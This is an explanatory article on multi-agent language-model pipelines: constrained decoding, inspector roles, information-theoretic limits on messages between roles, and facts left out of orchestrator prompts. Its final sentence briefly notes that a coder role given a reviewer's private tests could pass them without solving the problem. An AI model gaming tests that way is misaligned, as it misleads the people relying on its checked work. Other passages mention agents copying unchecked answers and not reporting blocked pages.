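2. The library works out which tokens could legally come next, given the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
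4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The software picks a token from what is left.

Suppose the reply must be an object with a `city` field. For the first token, the model gives 50% probability to "Sure", 30% to a code fence and 20% to an opening brace. Only the brace is legal, so *Z*, the total probability of the legal tokens, is 0.2, and the constraint raises the brace's probability to 100%. Inside the quotation marks around the city's value, nearly any text is legal, so *Z* is close to 1 and the constraint has almost no effect until the value ends.

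Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove that the method cannot hurt, given certain conditions. Let *Y* be the correct answer, written as the tokens *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>T</sub>, and let *Z*<sub>1</sub> to *Z*<sub>T</sub> be the sums at each step along the way. The probability of producing *Y* under the constraint is

*P*<sub>C</sub>(*Y*) = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*<sub>1</sub> × *Z*<sub>2</sub> × … × *Z*<sub>T</sub>).

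No *Z* is greater than 1, so enforcing the format never lowers the probability of the correct answer. If the model had a 40% chance of writing that answer in the right form and the *Z* values multiply to 0.8, enforcement raises the chance to 50%. The proof applies when the prompt and the preceding reasoning are the same with and without enforcement, and the schema permits the correct answer.

Enforcing an output format can lower accuracy when it blocks the labels the prompt asks for. Nguyen and colleagues prompted models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only near-synonyms such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%.

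Enforcing the format one token at a time can also produce an answer that the model rated as unlikely. Suppose the `city` field accepts only "Granada" or "Vienna" because the developer forgot Graz, which is the model's preferred answer. The model gives 90% probability to the token "Gra" and 10% to "Vienna", and both are allowed. After "Gra", however, the only allowed continuation is "nada", to which the model gave 1%. The pipeline will therefore output "Granada" 90% of the time, although the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.9% and gave "Vienna" 10%. Comparing whole answers would favour "Vienna" by about eleven to one. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that aim to compare whole answers, but doing so exactly takes too much computation, so the practical versions approximate it.

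Constrained decoding prevents most parse failures. When Lee and colleagues tested it on six open models and four formats, the share of valid replies rose from 55.7% to 92.2%. The remaining failures most likely occurred because a grammar cannot stop a reply from hitting the length limit. When Nguyen and colleagues enforced the schema for JSON output, Gemma2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7%, because their strict parser had rejected almost everything the model wrote without enforcement.

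### Does asking for a format make the model reason worse?

The worry that enforcing a format makes answers worse goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which compared JSON enforced by software, a plain instruction to use a format, and a two-step method in which the model answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer. Strict formats tended to hurt on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, but could help on classification, where a short list of possible answers leaves less room for error. The two-step method scored almost the same as free text. However, its separate formatting call adds another handoff, and with the small Llama 3 8B model that step introduced some mistakes of its own.

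Later work has mostly disputed the cause. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the software firm dottxt replied in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained runs were not set up equivalently. Lee and colleagues then tested the effects of the prompt and the constraint separately. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic with no mention of a format, with a prompt that asked for one, and with that prompt plus constrained decoding. In the open models, the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it with the prompt alone.

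On this evidence, most of the damage comes from asking for JSON in the prompt, and masking tokens adds little. Nguyen and colleagues go further and report that constrained decoding matches or beats unconstrained decoding on the same prompt, whereas Lee and colleagues found a small loss. Much of the disagreement probably comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer even in a malformed reply, but Nguyen and colleagues counted such a reply as wrong. Which scoring method suits a pipeline depends on the program that receives the output. If it rejects anything malformed, enforcing the schema is a clear gain. If it can find the answer in messy text, enforcing the schema helps little and may lower the score by a point or two.

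Merely asking a model for JSON can make it worse at mathematics, and Lee and colleagues point to the length of the reply as an explanation. In about 110,000 pairs of formatted and free-text replies, the formatted reply was shorter 71% of the time, and the median reduction across all pairs was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free text were most likely to become wrong where the format shortened or lengthened the reply the most. Models that normally write out their reasoning seem to skip steps when asked for a fixed format.

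*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that what matters is how much spare capacity the task leaves. Fan compared a simple request to think step by step with a long schema that had fields for the known values, the approach, each verified step and the final answer. MATH-Hard is a sample of difficult competition problems, and AIME is a harder American contest.

| Model and test | Free reasoning | Long JSON schema |
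|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, MATH-Hard | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MATH-Hard, limit of 2,048 tokens | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MATH-Hard, limit of 8,192 tokens | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH-Hard | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, AIME | 96.2% | 91.0% |

Most of Haiku's 36-point drop came from truncation. Under the lower token limit, 49% of its JSON replies were cut off, and 45 of the 49 truncated replies were wrong. None of GPT-4o-mini's replies hit the limit, a larger limit did not help, and its JSON replies were slightly longer than its free-form ones, so something other than lack of space hurt its performance. Fan's explanation is that keeping the structure competes with the mathematics, which fits the data but is not proved by it.

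Schema size strongly affects scores. Haiku scored 90.3% with a schema that had one reasoning field, 86.0% with a medium schema and 55.3% with a long one. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas, which would explain why they saw no loss in Haiku 4.5. For some models, leaving out the reasoning field is worse than using a long schema. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when it could only return an answer and 58.7% when it had one reasoning field. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply through a function call, which in practice left no room for visible reasoning, it got 10% right.

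The evidence is thinner for the strongest models. Under JSON, Opus 4.7 failed ten AIME problems that it had solved when answering freely and solved three that it had failed, a difference that chance could produce (*p* = 0.09). With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it writes the visible reply, it reached 94.7%. The evidence that Sonnet is unaffected is also weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later reran the long-schema condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's servers, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions did not change, so a real format effect remains possible. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss in Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano when they requested a format without enforcing it, and some gains on logic puzzles. Of two 2026 studies that Fan cites, one by Ray found that strict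 enforcement lowered scores by up to 8.7 points, while one by Yuan and colleagues found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

These findings are compatible if the penalty depends on how hard the task is for the particular model. A searcher that only has to return passage numbers should lose nothing, while a small model that must plan and fill in a nested object at the same time may lose a lot. Stronger models have come out since these tests, and a required format probably hurts their performance only on harder tasks.

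There is broad agreement that the remedy is to let the role reason first and format afterwards. Lee and colleagues had the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. This beat formatting in one go in 42 of 72 comparisons and did significantly worse in 2. Across all 72, it scored 6.8 points higher on average, but it used about twice the tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tested a one-call version in which the model writes freely and the schema takes effect only after it produces a token marking the end of its reasoning. This added fewer than 15 tokens per reply. On the eight-name task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 70.5% this way, compared with 62.7% when it had to reason inside the JSON object.

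### Valid messages with wrong content

Enforcing the format doesn't make the content correct. Jourlin's pipeline also translates questions into Cypher, a language for querying databases of linked facts. With constrained decoding, all 200 queries were valid Cypher, but only 79.5% returned the correct answer. That figure may be inflated, because the model being tested wrote 180 of the 200 questions.

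Enforcing a format can produce valid replies that don't contain an answer. When Lee and colleagues applied a grammar for XML, which marks fields with named tags, to GPT-5.4 nano on mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The replies were valid, but in place of an answer, the model wrote phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, and GPT-5.4 nano had no such trouble with JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

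Enforcing a schema can hide a failure that would otherwise be visible. Suppose the summariser in the lighthouse pipeline must fill in a required field called `place_of_study`, but the searcher stopped after passage 2. Without enforcement, the summariser might write "The passages do not say where Varga studied", which breaks the format and stops the program. With enforcement, it has to put something in the field, and either an empty string or a guess such as "Cork" would pass the check. A schema should therefore let a role report that a fact is missing, for example with a `null` value or a list of open questions, and the next role needs instructions for handling it. A fixed set of fields may also have no place for a rule or exception that a later role needs.

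Tighter schemas prevent some wrong content. Nguyen and colleagues call these *validity constraints*, as opposed to constraints on format alone. On a task that joins the last letters of four names, they required an answer of exactly four letters. In one example, a model had worked out the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the constraint produced "oyaa". Llama3-8B's score rose from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing the format alone had not raised it. A searcher's schema could likewise accept only the numbers of passages that the search engine returned, which would rule out references to passages that do not exist. Detecting that a searcher returned passage 2 but omitted passage 5 would still require a check on the evidence.

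### Schemas as the interface, with an inspector

*PRISMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. The system answers multi-hop questions from 21 million Wikipedia passages, with a 4-billion-parameter model in each trained role. Every role writes its output in named XML fields, and the program acts on what the fields contain. The Planner returns a list of sub-questions in which a placeholder stands for an earlier answer, for example "What is the capital of [ANSWER_0]?". The Solver returns its reasoning, its sources and an answer. An Inspector returns an explanation and, if something went wrong, the stage where it happened.

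For each sub-question, the system fetches passages and the Inspector checks them before the Solver sees them. If the sub-question is poorly worded, the Planner rewrites it. If evidence is missing, the system searches again with a new query based on the Inspector's explanation. After the Solver answers, the Inspector checks whether the cited passages support the answer, and can trigger another search or attempt. When an earlier answer is "Not found in the documents", the program rewrites or blocks any sub-question that depends on it, so the gap isn't passed unnoticed to the next hop.

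In one run, the question was what year the author of *The First Blast of the Trumpet* died. The Planner split it into who wrote the book and when that person died. The Solver correctly named John Knox, but the search for his date of death returned several men of that name, and the Solver picked a philanthropist who died in 1790. Every message followed the required format. The Inspector noticed that the answer was about the wrong John Knox. The system then searched again with the book's title in the query, and the Solver returned the right year, 1572.

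PRISMA scored 30.6% exact match on 500 MuSiQue questions. The best other trained system in the comparison scored 19.4%, but Liu and colleagues took that figure from the system's own paper, which used a different model and search set-up. GPT-5 with step-by-step retrieval scored 23.4%. On HotpotQA, PRISMA scored 50.2%, and two larger models from 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher with retrieval.

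How much of this is due to the Inspector depends on the measure. In the main run, the Solver's answers scored 28.4% before the Inspector triggered repairs and 30.6% after. The repairs fixed 13 questions and broke 2, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Removing the Inspector entirely lowered the score by 8.2 points. Part of the difference may come from its check on the passages, which improves the search before the Solver starts writing. But removing only the check on the Solver's answers lowered the score by 7.2 points, which better search does not explain. The before-and-after figure is the safer estimate of what late repairs add because it compares the same questions in the same run.

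The Inspector flagged at least one error in 89.6% of the failed questions, but it also intervened in 67.3% of the successful ones, so a developer could not use its flags alone to decide which answers to trust.

Liu and colleagues credit the schemas with making errors traceable and repairs possible, but they did not run the same roles with plain-text messages, so their results cannot show how much the schemas contributed. Training had a large effect, as the score fell to 20.0% with untrained copies of the model in every role. Each role's training reward included a term for valid format, and after training, format was mostly no longer the problem. Of the 2,555 errors the Inspector flagged in failed questions, 64.6% concerned retrieval and 1.3% concerned extracting the Solver's answer.

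A question about the distance between Nashville and Mark Day's birthplace in Tennessee was typical of the remaining failures. The Planner split the question correctly, and the Solver found that Day was born in Clarksville. The Inspector then noticed that no retrieved passage gave a distance in miles. The system kept searching but never retrieved the passage with the figure of 45 miles. Every role did its job in the right format, and the final message, "Not found in the documents", was true but scored 0.

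## How can a message fail to carry the answer?

The next role's program can read a message in the right format, but the message may still lack what that role needs to work out the answer. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, offers a way to measure how much a reader learns from a message.

### Measuring information in bits

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. It is roughly the average number of yes/no questions someone would need to settle a matter by asking the best possible questions, and its unit is the *bit*. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use the game Twenty Questions to illustrate this. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so about 20 answers pick out one object among a million. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy is

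*H* = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Suppose the answerer in the lighthouse pipeline has only the information that Varga studied in Graz, Vienna, Trieste or Cork, and assigns each city a probability of 1/4. The entropy is 2 bits, because one yes-or-no question can narrow the list to two cities and a second can identify the right one.

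*Mutual information* is the average amount by which a message reduces that uncertainty. If *Y* is the answer and *M* the message,

*I*(*Y*; *M*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *M*),

where *H*(*Y* | *M*) is the uncertainty left after reading the message. "Varga studied in Graz" removes both bits. "Varga studied in Austria" leaves two cities and removes one bit. "Varga moved to Cork in 1898" removes nothing, assuming that people's later moves say nothing about where they studied.

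Mutual information is an average, so it describes how a role usually writes. If the summariser names the city in six runs out of ten and says nothing useful in the other four, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 bits, and the mutual information is 1.2 bits.

Messages are rarely too short to carry the answer. *StateBridge* (2026) puts the capacity of 64 tokens at about 1,101 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and identifying the city takes only 2 bits. A summary also cannot contain more information about the answer than its source text (the data processing inequality).

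These calculations assume a reader who draws the best possible conclusion from every message. A message that contains zero bits about the answer can still make a real answerer do worse, as the mention of Cork does.

### Sufficiency, selection and utilisation

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, published in late November, studied decisions for which different agents hold different facts. They separate three requirements:

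- **Sufficiency.** The kind of message in use must be able to hold enough information to determine the answer. If the searcher can pass on only a relevance score for each passage, no score will tell the answerer where Varga studied.
- **Selection.** The sender must pick the relevant facts. The summariser that had room for Graz and wrote about harbour works instead failed here.
- **Utilisation.** The reader must use the facts correctly. An answerer that receives "Varga studied in Graz and later moved to Cork" and answers "Cork" has everything it needs and still gets it wrong.

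To tell the three failures apart, Chu and Shen generated artificial cases for which they could calculate the best possible prediction exactly. They ran these cases mainly on two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and used the smaller Gemma-4-E4B as a check. In most conditions a program copied the chosen facts into the message, so the sender could omit facts but not misstate them.

### Sending a verdict instead of the facts

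A customer ordered a type A or type B connector, and the warehouse shipped type A or type B. All four combinations are equally likely. One agent knows what the customer ordered, another knows what the warehouse shipped, and the question is whether the two match.

The agent that sees an order for type A correctly reasons that the shipment has a 50% chance of being type A, so it reports a 50% chance of a match. The other agent also reports 50%. They would send the same reports for all four combinations of order and shipment, so a reader learns nothing from them about whether the two match. If the agents had sent "A" and "B" instead, the reader would know that the order and shipment don't match.

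Chu and Shen call the information lost in this way the *reporting loss*. Let *Y* be the outcome, *U* all the private evidence, *S* whatever everyone knows, and *P*\* the agents' probabilities, calculated without error. The reporting loss is

Δ<sub>P</sub> = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*\*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*) = *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*\*).

The loss is the uncertainty left after reading the probabilities, minus the uncertainty left after reading the evidence itself. For the connectors, the first term is log 2 and the second is 0, so the loss is log 2 (about 0.693 *nats*, the units of the natural logarithm, or exactly one bit), which is all the uncertainty there was. The formula already assumes perfect probabilities, so reducing the loss requires a different kind of message rather than a better model or prompt.

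Probabilities do carry the answer when each piece of evidence means something by itself. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all of them see a shared inspection. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time, and it and all three sensors indicate a fault. The inspection gives odds of 3 to 1 and a sensor multiplies them by 7/3, so each agent arrives at 7 to 1. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, a probability of 97.4%, which is exactly what the raw readings give. With this correction, both Qwen models' reports gave the right probability for all 32 patterns of readings.

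A passage needed to answer a multi-hop question can look irrelevant on its own. Suppose the question is where the designer of a lighthouse studied. "Varga studied in Graz" is useful only when combined with "Varga designed the lighthouse". A role that reads only the passage about Graz, and reports how likely it is to answer the question, will reasonably give it a low score.

Chu and Shen measured the loss on a longer version of the connector task, in which a product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. A model that received the specifications through a fixed forwarding rule got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the gap came from the type of message. Answering "incompatible" every time would do about as well as combining the probabilities,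 because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible under the task's rules.

Across nine settings of a similar task, chosen to vary the reporting loss, Qwen3.5-27B's measured gap between sending probabilities and sending facts was always within 0.020 nats of the calculated loss. The smaller Qwen model's gap differed more from the calculated loss because the model also made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

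A probability can still give the reader much more information than a bare verdict. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of clues. The probability of "yes" starts at 50% and moves by 20 points, then 15, then 10. Alice knows the direction of the first step. Bob knows whether the second step goes in the same direction as the first, and Alice knows whether the third goes in the same direction as the second.

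Suppose the first step is up, so Alice sends 70%. Bob knows that the direction reverses and sends 55%. Alice can tell from 55% that the second step went down. Alice also knows that the third step continues in the same direction, which brings the probability to 45%, so the best answer is "no". If they exchange only "yes" and "no", Alice says "yes" and Bob, at 55%, also says "yes". Bob would have said the same at 85%, so Alice learns nothing and sticks with "yes". With these step sizes, exchanging only verdicts leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

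Sending probabilities works only if they are accurate, and the ones language models state often aren't. Shi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on Davidson and colleagues' two-player mazes, letting the players exchange either a proposed move or a probability for each move. Exchanging probabilities worked no better than exchanging moves for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and helped GPT-4.1-mini a little. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities. After four rounds, players using the corrected probabilities had solved at least twice as many mazes as players using the uncorrected ones.

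Part of that improvement comes from the layout of the mazes, where the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule, so it had probably learned something beyond the layout.

This implies that a pipeline should pass on the fact itself. A confidence score can go with it but is a poor substitute.

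### When the writer does not know the question

In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists whether the machine needs service for each error code, and another agent has the code that came up. If the agent with the manual has to write first, it doesn't have the code, so it must send the whole table to be sure of including the right entry. If the other agent sends the code first, one entry is enough.

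Letting the receiver ask about a single code saves more communication as the table grows. The question takes 6 bits for a table of 64 codes and 10 bits for 1,024, and the reply takes 1 bit in both cases. The length needed for a one-way message grows in proportion to the number of entries.

Chu and Shen tested 100 manuals, half with 16 entries and half with 64, and allowed 64 tokens of messages per case. Both Qwen models got all 100 right when the question came first. They got 74 right when a program instead sent as many labelled entries as would fit. About seven entries fitted, and these included the needed one in only 29 cases, so the reader guessed in the other 71. When the agent with the manual knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100, which confirms that the hidden question caused the difference.

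The models were worse than the program at filling the space. Qwen3.5-9B chose 2.8 entries to send on average, and the needed entry reached the reader in only 10 cases. Qwen3.5-27B chose 4.9, and the needed entry reached the reader in only 19.

Part of the problem was that the format wasted tokens by spelling out each entry as a label and a value. A full manual of 64 entries took 460 tokens. In hexadecimal, where one character covers four yes/no entries, the same manual and the question together took about 30. The table shows how many of 25 cases Qwen3.5-27B got right with the hexadecimal format.

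| Entries in the manual | Question first, 64 tokens | Compact code, 64 tokens | Compact code, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 256 | 25 | 22 | 25 |
| 1,024 | 25 | 18 | 22 |

For small manuals, a compact message sent blind works as well as asking. The scores of 22 and 18 in the 64-token column come from manuals that did not fit. The 22 in the last column has another cause, because the whole manual arrived.

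Asking first fails if the agent omits the question. Gemma omitted it in 32 of 50 exchanges, mostly by sending a correctly formatted but empty message, and got 35 right, compared with 37 for the method without a question. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the question and the needed entry. Qwen3.5-9B omitted the question less often, but when it did, the reader seldom reported that anything was missing. In 17 of the model's 18 errors in these exchanges, the reader reported complete certainty.

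The simplest way to tell a summariser in a pipeline what to keep is to put the user's question in its prompt. Some tools for shortening prompts also use the downstream question to decide what to keep. *GACC-Bench* (2026) contrasts two of these, LongLLMLingua and RECOMP, with LLMLingua-2, which prunes text without regard to the task.

The user's question doesn't always tell a role enough, though. Suppose a summariser reads passage 5 before anyone has found out who designed the lighthouse. It knows that the question is about where a designer studied, but it has no reason to think that the designer is Varga. A role may also be writing for several readers at once. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, define the *relay information loss* of a message as

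Δ = *I*(context; next target | next task) − *I*(message; next target | next task),

which is the information about the next role's result that was in the writer's context but not in the message. They prove that a message with no loss for the next role can still fail a later one, if the later role needs some detail that the next one's result does not reflect. If a fact-checker follows the answerer, for instance, "Varga studied in Graz" is all the answerer needs, but the fact-checker also needs to know that it came from passage 5. Over several handoffs, such gaps can accumulate.

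Yu and colleagues also deleted needed facts from messages. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one role finds an object and another uses it. Without the object's location and state in the message, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 89.5% to 84.3%, and the rates of two weaker models fell by 1.5 points each. On a simulated shopping site, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 30.3% to 22.5% when the message kept only the product's name, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell by only one point. The losses may be small because a role in these environments can look for the object or the product page again, which the answerer in the lighthouse pipeline cannot do.

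Rinberg and colleagues tested a back-and-forth exchange in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked the larger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes/no questions about Haiku's solution and then revised its answer. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, this rescued 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the benefit came from giving Haiku more chances to think. When Haiku answered its own questions, it rescued 19.1% of such problems on the GSM8K mathematics set, compared with 23.3% with Opus's answers, and on a contest set it did better without Opus.

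### A complete message and a wrong answer

With 1,024 entries in the manual and a limit of 256 tokens, the reader received the full table and the question every time, but got only 22 of 25 right when it had up to 4,096 tokens to reason in. Chu and Shen reran the same prompts with an allowance of 32,768 tokens, and the reader got all 25 right. Since the prompts were the same, the messages must already have contained the answers. The reader's errors therefore came from decoding, which means finding the right character in a long string and then the right bit in that character. The difference between the two runs is only three cases out of 25.

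A compact message leaves more work for the reader. On these large manuals, asking first got every case right with only 28 tokens of messages, but it took three model calls instead of one and used about 42,600 tokens of model processing per case, compared with 5,100 for the compact code. Whether asking first is worthwhile depends on whether the developer is more limited by space in the reader's context or by money for computing.

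Longer messages do not solve the problem either. In one of their maze tests, Shi and colleagues passed on a player's whole response, including any visible reasoning, instead of a move or some probabilities. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano then solved almost no mazes. GPT-5.4-nano can solve more than 85% of them when it sees the whole map, so the mazes were not too hard.

Some content can mislead the agent that reads it. In *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026), three agents worked on mathematics problems in turn, each reading what the earlier ones had written. Blanking out the earlier agents' stated answers raised accuracy by about 17 points when the agents had identical prompts and by about 11 when they had different roles. The later agents probably copied answers that they should have checked. When the agents had different roles, blanking out the reasoning instead of the answers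 lowered accuracy by up to 18.6 points. Every agent saw the original problem and could redo the work, so the experiment shows how agents treat a message but not how well messages transfer facts.

A developer can test whether a reader uses its messages. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) describes such a test for agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. The reader gets the real message, a message about a different example, a message it generated itself, or nothing, and the differences in its results show what the real message contributed. A developer can swap summaries in the same way, and if the answerer does as well with a summary written for another question, it is answering from memory.

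### What carries over from synthetic tasks

Chu and Shen split the evidence between agents from the start, while in a pipeline the handoffs split it, but the answerer is in the same position either way. The reporting loss is a mathematical result, so it applies to any pipeline that passes scores or verdicts to a reader that needs the facts.

The accuracy figures from these tests may not apply to real pipelines, where failure rates could easily be higher. The yes/no manuals had labelled entries, which made selection simple once the sender knew the question, but real passages are not labelled. A summariser also writes its own sentences, so it can distort facts as well as omit them. Most of these tests ruled out distortion by using a program that copied facts word for word.

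### Scoring a summary without looking at the answer

In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the quality of real summaries directly. They studied pipelines in which a small model, the *compressor* (the summariser in the lighthouse example), summarises a long document, and a larger model, the *predictor* (the answerer), answers from that summary. They wanted a score for the compressor alone, so that they could tell which of the two models to replace.

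They treat the compressor as a *noisy channel*, a link whose output depends partly on its input and partly on chance. The same document can lead to different summaries, and different documents can lead to the same vague one. The mutual information between document and summary measures how much of the document gets through. They estimate it in four steps:

1. Take *N* documents and have the compressor write *M* summaries of each. On two of the main datasets, both numbers were 20.
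2. For each summary, have a language model calculate the probability of writing exactly that text after reading the document it came from.
3. Calculate the same probability after reading each of the *N* documents, and average the results.
4. Divide the first probability by the average, take the logarithm, and average over all the summaries.

Written out, for documents *x* and summaries *z*, the estimate is

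*Î* = average over *i*, *j* of [ log *p*(*z*<sub>ij</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>) − log( (1/*N*) Σ<sub>l</sub> *p*(*z*<sub>ij</sub> | *x*<sub>l</sub>) ) ].

A bland summary such as "The patient received treatment" is about equally likely for any medical record, so the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0. If a summary is practically impossible for every document except its own, the ratio is *N* and the estimate reaches its maximum, log *N*. With 20 documents, that is about 3 nats, or 4.3 bits. In the experiments, the compressor also saw the question, and all the probabilities were conditioned on it.

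Larger compressors did better by this measure. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as the 1.5-billion version, and led to 1.6 times the accuracy with summaries 4.6 times shorter. If these figures describe the same summaries, total information rose by only about a fifth, and most of the gain per token came from shorter summaries. The real gain in information could be larger, since the biggest Qwen2.5 models had reached the estimator's upper limit on the medical records.

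How well the score predicts accuracy is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The headline correlation, *r* = −0.84, is between mutual information and *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a model rates the reference answer after reading the compressor's summary. It comes from one family of compressors on one collection of web pages. For accuracy, He and colleagues fitted curves in which the error rate falls as information per token rises. But each curve has three adjustable parameters, and they tested only three sizes of compressor per family, so almost any smooth decline would fit.

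The direct measurements of accuracy are more convincing. On questions about long medical records, replacing the smallest Qwen2.5 compressor with the 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60%, while replacing a 70-billion-parameter predictor with a 405-billion-parameter one raised it by at most 12%. On financial reports, the larger predictor raised accuracy by at most 1%. So a developer who can afford only one better model should probably use it for the role that reads the documents. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, though, and current small models may summarise well enough to reduce the gain from a larger compressor.

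He et al. also sorted the compressors' errors. The summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of them, had nothing relevant in 33.3%, and left out some details in 30.4%. In one case, the question was where a patient's cancer had spread. The record listed the brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone, but the summary named a brain tumour and the lymph nodes and covered the rest with "multiple metastases", so the predictor could not name the other sites.

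The estimator's more basic limit is that it measures information about the document, not the answer. Among 20 unrelated documents, the message "Ines Varga moved to Cork in 1898 and built eleven harbour works" could only have come from passage 5, so it would score close to the maximum even though it does not mention Graz. Giving the compressor the question makes such omissions less likely, but the estimator cannot detect them.

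The mutual information estimates also have practical limits. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues mostly used a different, larger model to calculate the probabilities. Changing that model shifted all the estimates by a constant amount, so the scores are useful for comparing compressors but not as absolute quantities. Chance sometimes pushed estimates below zero, which is impossible for true mutual information, so the team counted those as zero.

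Most of these experiments used a single summary. In a smaller one, the predictor could ask the compressor follow-up questions. The second round gave the predictor more information, but the third did not.

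## What do roles leave out when they write for the next role?

In most omissions, the message had room for the missing fact, but its writer left it out. This happens in instructions as well as in summaries. Many pipelines have an *orchestrator*, a role that divides up the task and writes the prompts for the other roles. Each of those roles has to work without whatever the orchestrator left out of its prompt.

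Some omissions are simple. In the office workflows of *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a role sometimes passed work to the right specialist but left out the article text the specialist needed. Reports back to an orchestrator also have gaps. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines search systems in which an orchestrator tells a second model, the executor, what to look up. In one run, the orchestrator requested GDP growth figures from the World Bank's website, but the site's no-robots policy stopped the executor from opening the page. Unless the executor reports the refusal, the orchestrator can't tell whether the page was blocked or the figure doesn't exist. Models in these systems also rephrased earlier queries more often than models working alone, and the rephrased queries added little new information.

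### Giving each role the facts it needs

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can choose what to tell each role. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six roles and supplies 7 to 13 fragments of information in shuffled order. A hidden answer key lists the fragments each role needs. One fragment is always a distractor, such as advice on naming tags in prompts, which helps the model writing the prompts but not the roles that will read them.

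In one scenario, five roles solve optimisation problems. A theorist and a coder alternate, each with a reviewer, and a dispatcher runs the loop. The instructions for reviewing the theory apply only to the theory reviewer. The instruction to end each turn with a short report applies to every role except the dispatcher, which only receives the reports.

The model completes every scenario in two ways. In the first, it lists the fragment numbers for each role. In the second, it writes the prompts in full, and a program checks each prompt for the distinctive phrases of every fragment. The program agreed with human labels in 712 of 716 cases.

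A model passes a scenario only if every role gets all of its fragments and no others. The 33 models passed 17.2% of scenarios on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%. Because a single error fails a scenario, Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 17.7% when it just had to list numbers, even though it gave roles 95.3% of the fragments they needed.

The breakdown by fragment, which covers 27 models, shows more clearly what goes missing. Every scenario has a piece of shared background that several roles need. Depending on the team's design, models left it out for acting roles, such as coders, 12.1% to 38.7% of the time and for reviewing roles 17.3% to 44.9% of the time. Reviewers went without it more often than actors in nine of the ten designs. These figures come from the version in which the model only lists numbers, so neither a length limit nor clumsy writing can explain them. Sun and colleagues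 think models overlook shared background because it does not belong to any one role's task. Without it, a reviewer gets a tidy prompt but cannot judge whether the work solves the problem.

Models also sent instructions to the wrong role. In one design, a planner and its critic work on `PLAN.md`, while a coder and its reviewer work on `SOLUTION.md`. Two nearly identical fragments explain how to handle the two files. Models sent them to roles that did not own the file at rates of 23.7% and 26.6%, and left them out of the right prompts at rates of 7.6% and 9.6%. In a variant of the same team with parallel workers, the wrong-role rates fell to 0.7% and 7.6%, but the omission rates rose to 9.8% and 17.0%. The error therefore depends heavily on the team's layout. If a model sends the reviewer's private tests to the coder, the coder can write code that passes them without solving the problem.

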